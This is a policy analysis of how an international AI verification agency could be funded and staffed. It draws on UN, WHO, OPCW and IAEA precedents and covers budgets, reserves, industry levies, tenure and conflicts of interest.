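A training limit that falls every year brings more data centres under inspection, so a verification agency that works as planned will cost more each year. It will also accuse some of the states that fund it. Founders therefore need funding that can grow and that no member can cut off because it dislikes a finding.

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed 20 budgets of existing bodies, which ranged from about $10 million a year for the IPCC to $3 billion for the International Space Station. The table adds rounded figures from the recent budgets of four bodies that AI proposals often use as models.

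| Body | Approximate yearly budget | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | $10 million | Voluntary contributions |
| OPCW | €85 million | Assessed contributions |
| IAEA, safeguards only | €160 million | Assessed contributions |
| CERN | 1.3 billion Swiss francs | Assessed contributions |
| WHO | $2.1 billion | Voluntary contributions, mostly earmarked |

Inspection is relatively cheap. Curl estimates that an AI body would cost $5–50 million a year if it only built scientific consensus, $50–500 million if it enforced standards and $1–10 billion if it did joint research. He expects politics to be a bigger obstacle than money for most of these tasks.

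### Assessed contributions

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member owes under an agreed scale. The United Nations recalculates its scale every three years, starting from each state's share of world income, averaged over several years. The formula then lowers the share of states with heavy foreign debts and of states whose income per head is below the world average. If a state's income per head is half the average, the adjustment for low income reduces the income counted by 40 percent. Richer states make up the difference. No state pays less than 0.001 percent or more than 22 percent of the budget, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. On a budget of $200 million, the minimum contribution would be $2,000 and the maximum $44 million.

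The UN currently charges three members almost half of its regular budget: the United States 22 percent, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The Congressional Research Service notes that some UN agencies use the same scale of contributions, while others have their own formulas. The International Maritime Organization charges members largely by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. Curl favours such formulas because, under them, the members that benefit most from the organization pay the most.

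If an AI body charged member states according to their computing power, each data centre a state declared would raise its contribution, giving it a reason to hide some. Tying votes to computing power as well would partly offset this, because declaring more would also bring more votes. It would be simpler to use the UN scale of assessments, which does not depend on anything the inspectors have to measure.

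A large payer can gain influence over a budget by threatening to withhold its assessed contribution, even though the contribution formally brings no control. Every member owes its share whether or not it likes the programme, and the members decide together how to spend the money. In 1985, however, the US Congress voted to limit the American contribution to 20 percent of the UN budget unless votes on the budget became proportional to contributions. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it agreed that the committee reviewing the budget outline should work by consensus. That gave the United States something close to a veto over the total budget without any change to the Charter.

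### How earmarking moves control to donors

A voluntary contribution can go into a common fund that the members control together, or the donor can earmark it, restricting it to a named purpose such as one disease or one country. Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, reports that donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN system's $60 billion in 2021, and nearly 80 percent of the money for its development work. The Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* gives a share of roughly 81 percent for development and humanitarian aid in 2023.

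Graham argues that rules allowing restricted contributions let rich states recover the control that equal votes deny them. If a hundred poorer states can outvote the donors on how to spend a common fund, a donor can keep its money out of that fund and choose the project itself. The governing body still votes, but it has no direct control over most of the spending. In *Money and multilateralism* (Graham, 2015), she describes the result as an "increasingly bilateral" United Nations. Restricted contributions then give donors much of the control they get from weighted votes at the IMF.

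Her historical evidence shows that this happened slowly. The UN's early technical assistance programmes relied on voluntary money but prohibited earmarks. From the 1960s, officials relaxed the rules after the Netherlands, Sweden and others offered extra money for particular purposes. These governments meant to add to their general contributions and had no plan to change who ran the UN. About 40 years later, other donors were using the relaxed rules to give earmarked money in place of general contributions. UN members agreed in 2018 to reverse the trend, but the unrestricted share of voluntary money has fallen since.

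*Financing the United Nations*, by Bayram and Graham, offers some evidence that states are more likely to give voluntary money when they disagree with the coalition that governs an organization, and more likely to accept mandatory payments when they agree with it. The evidence comes from two experiments and a study of American funding of the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. In an AI body, Washington and Beijing would probably disagree with the majority fairly often, so each would have a reason to pay for particular projects and resist a larger common budget.

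This evidence shows that control over the money has moved, but it is less clear how much the work has suffered. Political scientists compared 7,571 projects that several development organizations approved between 1990 and 2020 and found that earmarking reduced both performance and cost-effectiveness. Development projects differ greatly from inspections, however. Earmarking may also bring in money that donors would not otherwise give, and Graham herself expects that returning to general contributions would shrink total funding.

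Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, thinks earmarked money is particularly risky for bodies that set standards or judge their members' conduct, which would include an AI inspectorate. If the United States funded inspections of Chinese data centres only, the inspectors could look like American agents even if they followed every rule. A donor could also end an awkward investigation by letting its grant expire. Curl reports three rules that Daugirdas suggests: require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any one donor pays, and list in advance which restrictions are acceptable. An AI agency could, for example, accept money to train regulators in poorer countries but refuse any grant that names the state or company to be inspected.

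Such limits may cost the agency some income. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of 37 donor countries from 1990 to 2020, in which far-right governments gave on average 30 percent less earmarked money than others. One reason was that UN organizations would not accept every kind of project. For an inspectorate, it is probably worth losing this income, because the grants it turns away are the ones most likely to make other members doubt its findings.

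### WHO's attempt to reduce its dependence

The World Health Organization has tried harder than most to get out of this position. In 2022 its members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps from about a fifth of the 2022–23 base budget to half of it, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27. WHO also held its first "investment round" in 2024, asking donors to pledge money earlier and with fewer restrictions.

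The American withdrawal undid much of the gain. Two increases of 20 percent raise assessed income by 44 percent, but losing a member that owes 22 percent of the total leaves that income about 12 percent above its original level, unless the other members take over that share. WHO's members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the staff had first proposed, and WHO planned to shrink its workforce by nearly a quarter.

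Critics sometimes exaggerate the influence of donors. Curl mentions observers who thought WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Covid-19 because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. China gave little voluntary money at the time, so a wish to keep Chinese officials cooperating seems a better explanation. Still, founders can learn from how long WHO has taken to repair its funding. It is much easier to set a high assessed share in the first budget than to raise it once donors are used to choosing their own projects.

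### Fees, gifts, equipment and shares

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) hardly needs its members' money. Deere Birkbeck (2014), in *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization*, found that fees from private users, mostly for international patent and trademark services, supplied over 95 percent of its income. A government that threatens to withhold its dues therefore has little leverage over the staff. However, the staff may listen more to the companies that buy their services than to states that want something else. Deere Birkbeck reports that members regularly call for WIPO to be more "Member-driven" and that developing countries want a change in the staff's institutional culture.

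An AI body would have less to sell than WIPO, because companies want patents but few would volunteer for an inspection. Curl suggests that if governments required leading developers to undergo audits, 45 companies paying around $200,000 each would bring in about $10 million a year. That would help a standards body but cover only a small part of an inspectorate's costs.

Philanthropy can move faster than governments. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that foundations immediately set up an interim body to gather experts and help governments coordinate their rules while states negotiate a permanent body. They estimate that American private foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third averages roughly $17 million a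 year, which would pay for an assessment panel but not for inspections on several continents. Foundations also have their own priorities. The Gates Foundation has provided around a tenth of WHO's money in recent years, much of it for polio. Some of the richest potential donors to an AI body made their fortunes in the companies it would examine.

Members can also contribute in kind. About 90 percent of the contributions to building the ITER fusion reactor are components, which each member orders mostly from its own industry. This makes the project easier to defend at home, because the money creates jobs there and the members learn how to build the parts. But the central organization has little control over suppliers it did not choose and does not pay. In 2022 engineers found defects in large components that members had delivered, and the repairs contributed to years of delay. Members of an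 AI body might contribute chips, cloud computing or staff on loan. Donated chips would lose value quickly, and other members could reasonably fear that the donor had left a backdoor in them.

In an investment model, members buy shares and expect a return. Intelsat's members contributed capital roughly in proportion to their use of its satellites, and revenue from telephone and television traffic paid them back. This arrangement suits a body with customers. A joint AI laboratory could raise capital this way if it sold access to its models, but its owners would lose money whenever it withheld a model it considered unsafe.

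### Late payment, withholding and withdrawal

Most members of the United Nations eventually pay, but late payment can do almost as much damage as default. The United Nations reports that members owed it $859 million in arrears at the end of 2023 and that it started 2024 with $67 million in cash reserves. Its financial rules then required it to return $114 million of "unspent" money to members as credits, even though the money was unspent partly because some members had never paid it.

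In 2025 the United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget. Yeo (2026), in testimony to Congress, put its unpaid dues at more than $2 billion, or 95 percent of all arrears to that budget. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned members of "imminent financial collapse" by July (Massoud, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, 2026). On 30 June the General Assembly dropped, for a four-year trial, the rule that made the UN return money it had never received, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Even with this change, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the cash to run out by the end of August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He said the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027.

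The crisis eased in September, when the United States paid $725 million and China paid $641 million towards the regular budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Members' dues are payable early in the year, so for months the UN's ability to pay its staff had depended on when these two governments chose to send money. At the end of September the United States still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

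Much of the peacekeeping debt comes from deliberate withholding. The UN charges the United States 26.15 percent of peacekeeping costs, but a 1994 law caps American payments at 25 percent, and the gap adds to the debt each year. Some American payments to the UN system also routinely arrive about a year late. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* traces this practice to withholding under President Reagan.

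The shortage has led to large cuts in staff and operations. The UN has cut 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026), although voluntary departures and reassignments softened the effect on individuals. Peacekeeping missions cut spending by 15 percent and troops by 25 percent, according to *United Nations Budget* by the advocacy group Better World Campaign. Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025) puts the cut in the approved regular budget at only about 7 percent. An organization that receives its money late may therefore have to shrink by more than its members voted for.

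A state that withdraws from an organization stops owing new contributions and often leaves old ones unpaid. The United States gave WHO a year's notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026 without paying about $260 million that WHO said it owed for the previous two years. That month, President Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN entities. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) reports that the United States has also ended the vast majority of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies.

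The 66 organizations included the IPCC but not the IAEA. An agency that inspects a rival's weapons programme may be easier to defend in Washington than one that publishes scientific assessments. This offers some hope for AI verification, but only while the American government thinks inspecting other countries is worth being inspected itself.

The usual penalty for non-payment is weak. A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote and paid just enough to keep it. An AI treaty could suspend votes after one year and charge interest. It should not suspend inspections, because a state that wanted to escape them could stop paying.

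Some allowance for real hardship makes sense. During its 2011 debt crisis, Greece could not afford both its own research institutes and its dues to CERN, so CERN temporarily suspended the payments and kept Greece as a member. A council can be lenient in such a case because a small debtor does not threaten the budget. The largest payers need stricter terms, although they are also the hardest to punish.

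### A budget for an AI verification agency

The following budget is invented, but its orders of magnitude are realistic. It assumes an agency that monitors 100 large data centres and evaluates 40 advanced models a year.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 people at an average of $250,000, including pensions and allowances | $100 million |
| Travel | Six visits a year to each site by four inspectors, at $5,000 per inspector ($12 million); ten short-notice inspections at $300,000 ($3 million) | $15 million |
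| Secure computing | 2,000 AI chips at $50,000 each, including servers and networking, with replacement every four years ($25 million); power ($3 million); maintenance and guards ($7 million) | $35 million |
| Model evaluation | $1 million per model: half for outside specialists, half for computing time at the developers' own sites | $40 million |
| Premises, interpreters and meetings | Fixed sum | $10 million |
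| Total | | $200 million |

If each routine visit lasts five days, the inspectors spend 12,000 working days a year at the sites. With 150 inspectors among the 400 staff, each is away for 80 working days a year. The other 250 staff evaluate models, compare declarations with records of chip sales and power use, protect the agency's computers and run the offices.

The total is a little more than the IAEA spends on safeguards and falls in the middle of Curl's range for enforcing standards. The total depends mostly on how many sites the agency must visit. If a falling training limit brings 300 data centres under inspection, travel costs rise by $24 million and the agency needs 300 more inspectors, at $75 million, which brings the total to about $300 million. Paying the original 400 staff enough to compete with AI companies, at an average of $400,000 each, would add $60 million.

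Growth on this scale would be a political problem. For long periods, IAEA members have held the agency's budget nearly flat in real terms while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew. An AI treaty should therefore tie the new body's budget to the number of declared sites and models, so that it does not need a new political deal every time its workload increases.

### When the largest payer stops

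Suppose the agency uses the UN scale and a member that owes 22 percent stops paying. The agency loses $44 million a year. If the other members pay in equal monthly instalments, a reserve's size in months of normal spending, divided by the missing share of the budget, gives the number of months it will last. A two-month reserve lasts 2/0.22, or about nine months. The last column shows the effect if the second-largest payer, at 20 percent, also stops.

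| Reserve in months of spending | Size | Months covered without 22 percent of income | Months covered without 42 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 million | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | $33 million | 9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | $50 million | 14 | 7 |
| 6 | $100 million | 27 | 14 |

Members usually pay once a year, so the timing of their payments matters. Suppose the largest payer sends nothing and the second-largest sends its $40 million only in September, the month China paid the UN in 2026. Until then, the agency has $116 million from the other members and a two-month reserve of $33 million, which together last until the last days of September. If the $40 million arrived a few weeks later, the agency would be unable to pay salaries and would have to cancel inspections.

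Once the reserve is gone, the agency has to cut $44 million a year. Leases and computing contracts are hard to cancel, so most of the cuts would probably be to staff. If all of them were, a dispute with one member could force the agency to lay off 176 of its 400 staff, including people who had nothing to do with the finding that started the dispute.

A six-month reserve would give the other members more than two years to persuade the member that isn't paying or agree on higher shares. They could build the reserve with a 10 percent surcharge over five years. Governments dislike leaving $100 million in an agency's bank account, and their auditors will ask why it is there. The treaty should therefore fix the size of the reserve and state that, while any member is in arrears, members can't reclaim the money or treat it as an underspend.

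Founders can also reduce the share that any one member pays. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme proposed doing this at the UN with a much lower ceiling. If no member of the AI agency paid more than 12 percent, a default by the largest would cost $24 million a year, and a two-month reserve would cover the loss for almost 17 months. Members other than the two richest AI powers would have to pay about 31 percent more than under the UN scale. They may well object to this subsidy, and the two powers may not want to lose the influence that comes with a large share.

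### A levy on developers

States could also make the industry pay. As of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres. A levy of 0.1 percent on that sum would raise $725 million a year, more than three times the example agency's annual budget. A levy of about 0.03 percent would raise $200 million.

Total investment is a crude basis for charging firms, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Charging only American firms would also be unfair when the agency inspects developers elsewhere. A charge on sales of advanced chips, or on computing capacity above a threshold, would fit the agency's work better. Whatever the basis, the members should settle the budget first and then set the rate that covers it. If the rate is fixed, the agency will have too much money during a boom and too little in a slump,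 when developers may be most tempted to cut spending on safety.

Governments can collect the levy and pass it on, or companies can pay the body directly. EU members use the first method for customs duties, keeping a quarter as a collection fee. Companies would find this familiar, but a government that could withhold its assessed contribution could also withhold the levy. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, use the second method. They bill companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, relying on governments to report which companies these are and how much oil they received. When a government fails to report, the Funds do not know whom to bill. An AI agency would have less trouble with this, because it would need to know who owns the large data centres anyway. It would still need national laws that let it recover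 unpaid bills in court.

Charging those who are inspected has a precedent in arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that owned chemical weapons had to pay for verifying that the weapons were destroyed. Some reimbursements reached the OPCW late, which added to its cash shortages in its early years.

If four companies paid for the whole agency, each would supply a quarter of its income on average, a larger share than the United States supplies to the UN. The companies could threaten to challenge their bills in court or to move data centres to a country outside the treaty. They might also ask for something in return. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on company fees for much of its work on new medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. Patients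 have benefited from faster reviews, but the negotiations also give the companies a regular say in how the FDA works.

The treaty can weaken this influence. The levy should be a legal duty with a fixed formula, and no payment should depend on an inspection's result or speed. The money should go into a fund that the plenary controls, so that inspectors never know whether a particular company has paid. Payers should have no seat on the council. Assessed contributions could cover the agency's core staff, about half of the budget in the example, and the levy could cover computing, travel and evaluations, so that no single government or company could close the agency.

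A levy may still lack enough political support. The United States fought the proposed charge on shipping emissions, and it would probably resist an international charge on its most valuable companies even more strongly. States can approve assessed contributions through ordinary budgets, without giving an international body the power to tax. A sensible treaty would start with assessed contributions and let members add the levy later by a large majority.

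### Why a joint laboratory costs far more

An inspectorate needs only enough computing power to check other people's models, while a laboratory building comparable models has to match what their developers spend. At the prices in the example budget, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $5 billion, or $1.25 billion a year if the laboratory replaces the chips every four years. Electricity adds about $160 million a year. Computing alone would therefore cost about seven times as much per year as the entire inspectorate, and roughly as much as CERN.

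Even this $5 billion cluster would be modest for a leading developer, since it would cost less than 1 percent of what the four American firms planned to invest in 2026. Curl notes that some proposals for AI bodies exceed $100 billion and doubts that governments could match the private sector. He considers research on risks much more affordable because it often requires only enough computing power to test and adjust existing models.

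An inspectorate that loses a fifth of its income to a missed payment can visit fewer sites for a year and recover later. But if the laboratory lost a fifth of its capital halfway through building a cluster, it might be left with chips it couldn't afford to power, and they would be out of date by the time members agreed on new money. Members should therefore commit their contributions for at least one full generation of hardware, about four years, before the laboratory orders it.

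## Who works for the body and whom they answer to

The example inspectorate spends half its budget on staff, and the rest achieves little if governments do not trust them. The usual rules for international officials come from two articles of the United Nations Charter. Article 100 forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main test in hiring, with "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. United Nations (2002) applies that test to all UN staff, including those in separately funded bodies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats it almost word for word.

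Under UN Women's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023), an official is in no sense a representative of a government, even when on loan from one. UNFPA's version, *Standards of conduct*, also requires officials to consider how their behaviour may look to others. During the campaign to choose the next Secretary-General, a UN circular warned staff that labelling their comments as personal opinions would not excuse them, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026).

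These rules are hard to enforce because a government can offer its citizens working there a good job when they come home, or make life difficult for their relatives. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, then the president of the police organization Interpol, while he was visiting the country. Founders can't remove this pressure, but they can decide how much officials' futures depend on their home governments.

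### Career posts or fixed terms

An official with a career post can annoy a government without worrying about contract renewal, and has time to become good at the job. Fixed terms free up posts for people from other countries and bring in newer knowledge, which matters a great deal in AI because an evaluator's methods may be out of date within two or three years.

The OPCW employs staff for fixed terms but has made exceptions for two decades. Nearly all its professional staff, except those in language services, must leave after seven years, according to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). In 2006 the members let the director-general keep some people longer, "as a one-time measure", until April 2012 (OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, 2006). Shortly before this power was due to expire, the OPCW amended it and again called it a one-time measure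 (OPCW, 2011). Since 2014 the members have also repeatedly allowed the secretariat to rehire former inspectors.

The OPCW clearly lost expertise because of the tenure limit. In 2023, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their terms, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Junior inspectors had less field experience than usual because of the pandemic. Rehired inspectors may now stay for up to three years and fill at most a fifth of inspector posts. In a separate amendment, OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the tenure policy might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job.

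That year the members let the director-general extend up to ten contracts by one year at a time, for at most three years. Some states blocked a wider rehiring scheme because they feared it would further disadvantage regions with few staff. They gave way in March 2025, when the OPCW opened as many as 20 posts to former staff for a second seven-year term, normally after a three-year break (OPCW, 2025). The council will review the scheme in 2027.

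If nobody may stay longer than seven years, at least a seventh of the staff leave every year. If new inspectors need two years to become fully competent, about 29 percent of inspectors are still learning at any time, compared with 17 percent under a 12-year limit. In a new organization, everyone hired in the first year also reaches the limit together, so founders should give the first recruits contracts of different lengths.

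A short limit on service also makes officials think about their next employer, which in this field is likely to be a company they have inspected. An AI inspectorate would probably do best to make perhaps a third of its staff permanent, so that they can train the others and keep the records usable, and to hire the rest for five-year terms, renewable once.

### Quotas or open competition

The UN calculates a "desirable range" of posts for each member state. The formula divides 40 percent of posts equally among member states, 55 percent according to their financial contributions and 5 percent according to population. Applied to a team of 60 at current contribution rates, it would give the United States about 7.5 posts, China about 7.3 and a small, poor state roughly an eighth of a post. These are targets for the secretariat as a whole, and senior appointments depart from them much more than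 overall staffing does.

Researchers traced the nationality of the people who held about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007. They divided each country's share of these posts by its share of world population. Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the highest ratios. Sweden has about 0.1 percent of the world's people but held 4.3 percent of the posts from 1950 on. China averaged about 1 percent, although the People's Republic took over China's seat only in 1971. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 percent of the posts in 2007, with about 12 percent of world population.

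The countries that did well paid more, had more graduates and invested more in diplomacy. Over time, a country whose share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point gained about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in its share of senior posts. This is a correlation, and a government that opens embassies may also be doing other things to win influence. The Nordic countries may owe their success partly to a reputation for fairness, though the study's measures of neutrality did not predict who got the posts.

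Some senior UN posts have in effect belonged to one state for years. According to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024), France has held the top post in peacekeeping, the United States in political affairs, Russia in counter-terrorism and the United Kingdom in humanitarian affairs. This practice would be especially damaging in an AI body. If an American always ran model evaluation and a Chinese official always ran inspections, each department would come to serve one state's interests.

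Open competition by itself would fill an evaluation team largely with people from the few countries that have leading developers, and other member states would then have little reason to believe its findings. Concentration may also hurt performance. Among 14 UN agencies, those whose professional staff came from fewer countries received lower ratings from donor governments, though such a small sample is weak evidence. Limiting how many staff can come from each country seems better than guaranteeing each country a share, because no state is then entitled to a post and the body can leave a post empty until a competent candidate applies.

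### Staff on loan

Secondment, the loan of an official who remains employed by a government or firm, is quick and cheap. It suits conferences such as the AI summits, for which Velasco and colleagues propose that each host appoint some of the staff. In an inspectorate, however, a seconded official can comply fully with Article 100 and still have a reason to please the employer who will decide on their next promotion.

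During the Cold War, nearly all Soviet officials at the UN were on loan, and Moscow could recall any of them. A US Senate committee claimed in 1985 that about a quarter of them were intelligence officers. The committee was not a neutral source, but the United States later faced similar accusations. The UN Special Commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent by governments. Reports in 1999 alleged that American intelligence had used the commission's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The allegations gave Iraq a useful argument against letting inspectors back in. When the Security Council replaced the commission that year, it required the new body's staff to be UN employees under Article 100.

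An AI body will still want some staff on loan, since national institutes have specialists it can't hire. It could limit them to training, research and test design, pay their salaries itself during the loan, and keep them away from inspections and confidential data.

### Whether nationality shapes what officials do

Governments compete for posts because they expect their nationals to help them. In *Divided loyalties*, Heinzel (2021) tested this expectation at the World Bank, where a team leader supervises each project and checks how the borrowing government awards contracts. He compared the same team leaders' records on projects in their home countries and elsewhere, using more than 50,000 contracts from 1,729 projects between 2000 and 2017.

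Local companies won about 80 percent of these contracts overall. When the team leader was working in their home country, a local company's chance of winning rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in three versions of the analysis, and by 6 points in a fourth that also controlled for conditions in each country and year. Heinzel concludes that the staff were using local knowledge to find capable suppliers. Favouritism seems a less likely explanation because restricted bidding, which shuts out competitors and often accompanies corruption, fell by 7 or 8 points in three versions and did not change detectably in the fourth.

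This is good news for development projects, where the World Bank wanted to use more local firms. It is much less reassuring for inspections, because an official who reports a violation by his own country directly defies its wishes. Heinzel also cites a survey in which UN workers thought foreign staff were more impartial towards national actors than staff working in their home countries. An AI body should therefore not send anyone to inspect a site in their own country, even if most such inspectors would do it honestly.

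Officials also differ in ways unrelated to nationality. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, studied 835 IMF officials who had primary responsibility for a borrowing country at some time between 1980 and 2016. Because the officials moved between countries, the researchers could measure how far each one's loan conditions departed from the IMF's usual demands in similar circumstances. They then used an official's record in other countries to predict the conditions on the next loan. An official whose bias was one standard deviation higher added 2.2 conditions, or about 6 percent.

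The effect was no longer statistically significant for close allies of the United States, perhaps because governments take more interest in those loans. Officials from economics departments known for favoring free markets demanded more spending cuts and liberalization, and the study found no significant evidence that working at the IMF changed these leanings. AI evaluators could differ in the same way. Someone trained among researchers worried about catastrophic risk may interpret an ambiguous test result differently from a former product engineer. For important findings, the body should have a second team with a different background repeat the evaluation.

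### How to choose the head

The choice of director-general affects both policy and hiring. Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), in *Partisan technocrats*, found that the IMF required less liberalization of labour markets when its managing director came from the political left. A study of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 found that a country with one of its nationals as head or deputy head gained about 4 percent more professional staff per year than it otherwise would have. At that rate, a country with 100 professional staff would have about 20 more after five years. The study found no such effect on support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally. Countries also gave more voluntary funding when one of their nationals was in charge, and this funding accompanied some of the growth in staff.

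At the UN, the Security Council recommends a Secretary-General to the General Assembly, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. The winner must therefore be acceptable to the great powers, but the process rewards candidates who have avoided offending any of them and encourages deals over other senior posts. At the World Health Organization, the executive board draws up a shortlist and all members vote by secret ballot. This gives candidates more reason to appeal to a wide range of states, though not necessarily to those where AI developers are based.

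A reasonable compromise would be for an AI inspectorate's council to choose the director-general by a two-thirds vote in a secret ballot, subject to approval in the plenary. The leading powers would have influence over the choice but no veto. A single seven-year term would free the director-general from campaigning for re-election, and the dismissal rules that José Bustani lacked would protect the director-general during that term. The director-general should probably come from a country without a leading AI developer, at least at first.

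### A state's right to refuse inspectors

A state can refuse individual inspectors, even well-chosen ones, under both the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Under the standard agreement, the director general proposes inspectors to a state by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. The Additional Protocol reverses the default, so that an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

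Iran has used this right to pressure the agency. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, shortly after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to Director General Rafael Grossi. Grossi protested strongly, but the agreement allowed the withdrawal.

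Founders can't abolish the right to refuse inspectors, because states have genuine worries about spies and would hardly let a rival choose who enters a secret facility. But founders can make the right harder to abuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot remove anyone from the team. An AI treaty should also limit how many inspectors a state can refuse, and the limit has to apply to each speciality separately. If a state could refuse any tenth of the example agency's 150 inspectors, it could refuse 15. If only 12 of the 150 knew how to check the chips in a training cluster, the state could refuse all 12 and stay within its limit.

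### Pay beside the laboratories

The UN bases professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one, and aims to keep them 10 to 20 percent higher. An experienced specialist at the P-4 grade in New York earns very roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year after tax, including a cost-of-living supplement. AI developers offer far more. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's stock awards averaged around $1.5 million per employee.

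The gap in salaries is smaller after tax, because most countries don't tax UN pay. The OpenAI salary would be perhaps $320,000 after tax in California, about twice the UN figure, though the OpenAI job is more senior. Most of the difference in total pay comes from the shares, which no public body can match. An average cost of $400,000 per person, the higher figure in the example budget, would bring the inspectorate closer to the laboratories on salary but leave it well behind on total pay.

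National institutes have found ways around this. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what the developers pay. It has still hired senior researchers from them, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can offer access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and direct access to ministers.

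An international body could offer most of these. It can also recruit worldwide, whereas governments often restrict sensitive posts to their own citizens or to people who can pass national vetting. But it would need a separate pay scale for technical staff. Other officials will resent this, and finance ministries will question paying evaluators more than ambassadors.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might like to join one. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a core committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. Its working groups, each of similar size, could include up to three people with industry ties. The EU's AI Act likewise requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider. Such rules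 suit a panel of professors who meet a few times a year. But a full-time inspectorate needs many more people who have trained large models, and most of them learned to do so at a company.

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to define. An evaluator who still holds $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000, at least half of a P-4 official's yearly take-home pay, if a bad finding lowered the stock's value by 5 percent. Staff should have to sell their shares, but those who come from private companies can often sell only when the company allows it. Until they sell, they should not work on that company's models or its competitors' models, since a finding against a competitor could make their shares more valuable.

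Former employment is harder to judge. Someone who recently worked for an AI company may go easy on old friends there, or may have left in anger and be looking for faults. They also know where the weaknesses are likely to be. A two-year ban on examining a former employer's models would let the body use that knowledge while someone else makes the decision.

The most difficult conflict of interest is an official's hope of a future job, because nobody has to declare it. Making officials wait a year before joining a company they have examined would reduce the temptation, but they would need an income during that year. If a seventh of a 60-person team left each year, a year's pay for everyone who left would cost about $2.1 million, at the example agency's average of $250,000 each. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Instead of relying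 on staff contracts, the treaty should require member states to forbid developers to hire these officials during the waiting period.

### Trade secrets and model weights

An evaluator may see how a company trains its models, where its safeguards fail and, in the worst case, the model weights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline people who break them and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. The convention also exempts the organization from liability for leaks by its staff. An AI body would need a similar clause, because stolen weights could be worth many times its annual budget. Developers will therefore care much more about preventing theft than about punishing it.

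American and Chinese companies would probably object to evaluators from each other's countries. Both have reason to worry, because Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the history of the Iraq commission suggests that Washington may also be tempted to use inspectors for intelligence. But if each side excluded the other's nationals from all the work, neither would believe the results.

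Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a milder form of this problem. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, has sent inspectors from each country to the other's plants. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges at Resende, to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to let the IAEA track the nuclear material while parts of the machines remained hidden.

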